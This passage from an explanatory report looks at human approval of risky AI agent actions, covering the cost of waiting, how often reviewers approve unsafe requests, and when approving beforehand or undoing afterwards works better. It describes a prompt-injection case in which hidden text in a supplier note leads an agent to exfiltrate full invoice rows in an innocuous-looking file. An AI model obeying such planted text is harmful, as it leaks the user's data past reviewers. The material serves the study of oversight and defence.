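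The artificial reply can also mislead the agent. An agent that receives a "queued" message might tell the customer that the confirmation is on its way, and Atomix might then discard the confirmation. The reply to a payment is harder to imitate because the next step may need the bank's real reference number.

### What waiting costs

In Cordon's tests, a plain agent took 25.6 seconds on average to finish a risky workflow. When Cordon asked for approval and always received it, the average was 31.4 seconds, 22.7% longer, including the wait for approval. Without that wait, Cordon's runs were about a quarter faster than the plain ones, partly because the agent made fewer calls to the language model.

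A real reviewer would probably be slower. If the work took 19 seconds and the review took 33, a typical time in the study described below, each workflow would take about 52 seconds, twice as long as without Cordon. That assumes the reviewer is at their desk. A request that arrives at 6 p.m. may wait until morning, and by then the hotel room may be gone or cost more.

Holding back one agent's actions can also delay other agents. Under Atomix's commit rule, later work on a booking waits for earlier work to finish, so an agent that hangs can hold up others until the software stops waiting for it.

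### How carefully people review requests

Many systems ask a person before an agent does something risky, but if that person approves by mistake, the action still goes through. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and asked each person to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions.

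In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text hidden in a supplier's note tricks the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

The groups saw different amounts of information:

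| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

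Reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw the usual short description. They made the fewest mistakes when they were told the consequence, for example that the agent built the attachment from full invoice rows. But the gap between the last two rows, 7.9 points after adjustment, may be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

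The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is presumably far more than in ordinary work, and reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may become less watchful. The statements shown to reviewers were also always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them missed about one violation in ten.

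Other evidence suggests that many people don't read the requests at all. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

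People switch off approval requests partly because an agent may make hundreds of them in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, found that most commercial systems show the user a bare command on a single line. It also describes systems that interrupt people only for risky actions, but found none in commercial use.

Even software practitioners don't always check an agent closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

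*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users write in advance with approval of each action and with automatic review. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and that their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. A person had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions. One reason may be that the rules could pass a decision back to the user, who then had to judge a single request, as when approving each action.

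### Approval beforehand or undo afterwards

Undoing changes afterwards works best when an agent makes many small changes that nobody outside has seen and a person can easily judge the result. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 edits on a programmer's own computer. Reviewing each for 33 seconds would take almost two hours, and by the end the programmer would probably be approving them without reading. Running the finished program takes a few minutes, and if it fails, the programmer can restore the old files from a saved copy. Some faults take longer to appear, so the programmer needs to keep the copy for a while.

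Approval beforehand works best for a rare action that nobody can undo, such as a $50,000 transfer to a new supplier. The transfer can't be reversed once the supplier has withdrawn the money, but a reviewer can first take ten minutes to phone the supplier and compare the account number. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study were imperfect, but they stopped about three-quarters of unsafe requests when they saw the consequence.

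The number of requests therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 calls would take more than nine hours, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones would take about four and a half minutes and let the reviewer consider each one carefully. This would save much less time in customer service, where Waghmare and Sufi's classes hardly reduced the number of requests.

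Reviewers also refuse actions they should allow. If reviewers performed like the study's best-informed group on 10,000 irreversible actions, 100 of them wrong, they would stop about 76 of the wrong actions but also refuse about 1,400 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. A wrong refusal is also usually easier to repair than a wrong approval, since the agent can ask again with a better explanation. Requiring approval is still a poor choice when the irreversible action is trivial, such as a routine reply to a customer.

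A system can hold actions between these extremes for a set time, then release them unless someone cancels. This lets a person judge a finished email without requiring a decision on every one, but an email that nobody checks in time is still sent. The method suits an invoice that can wait until tomorrow better than a reply to a customer who needs an answer within a minute.
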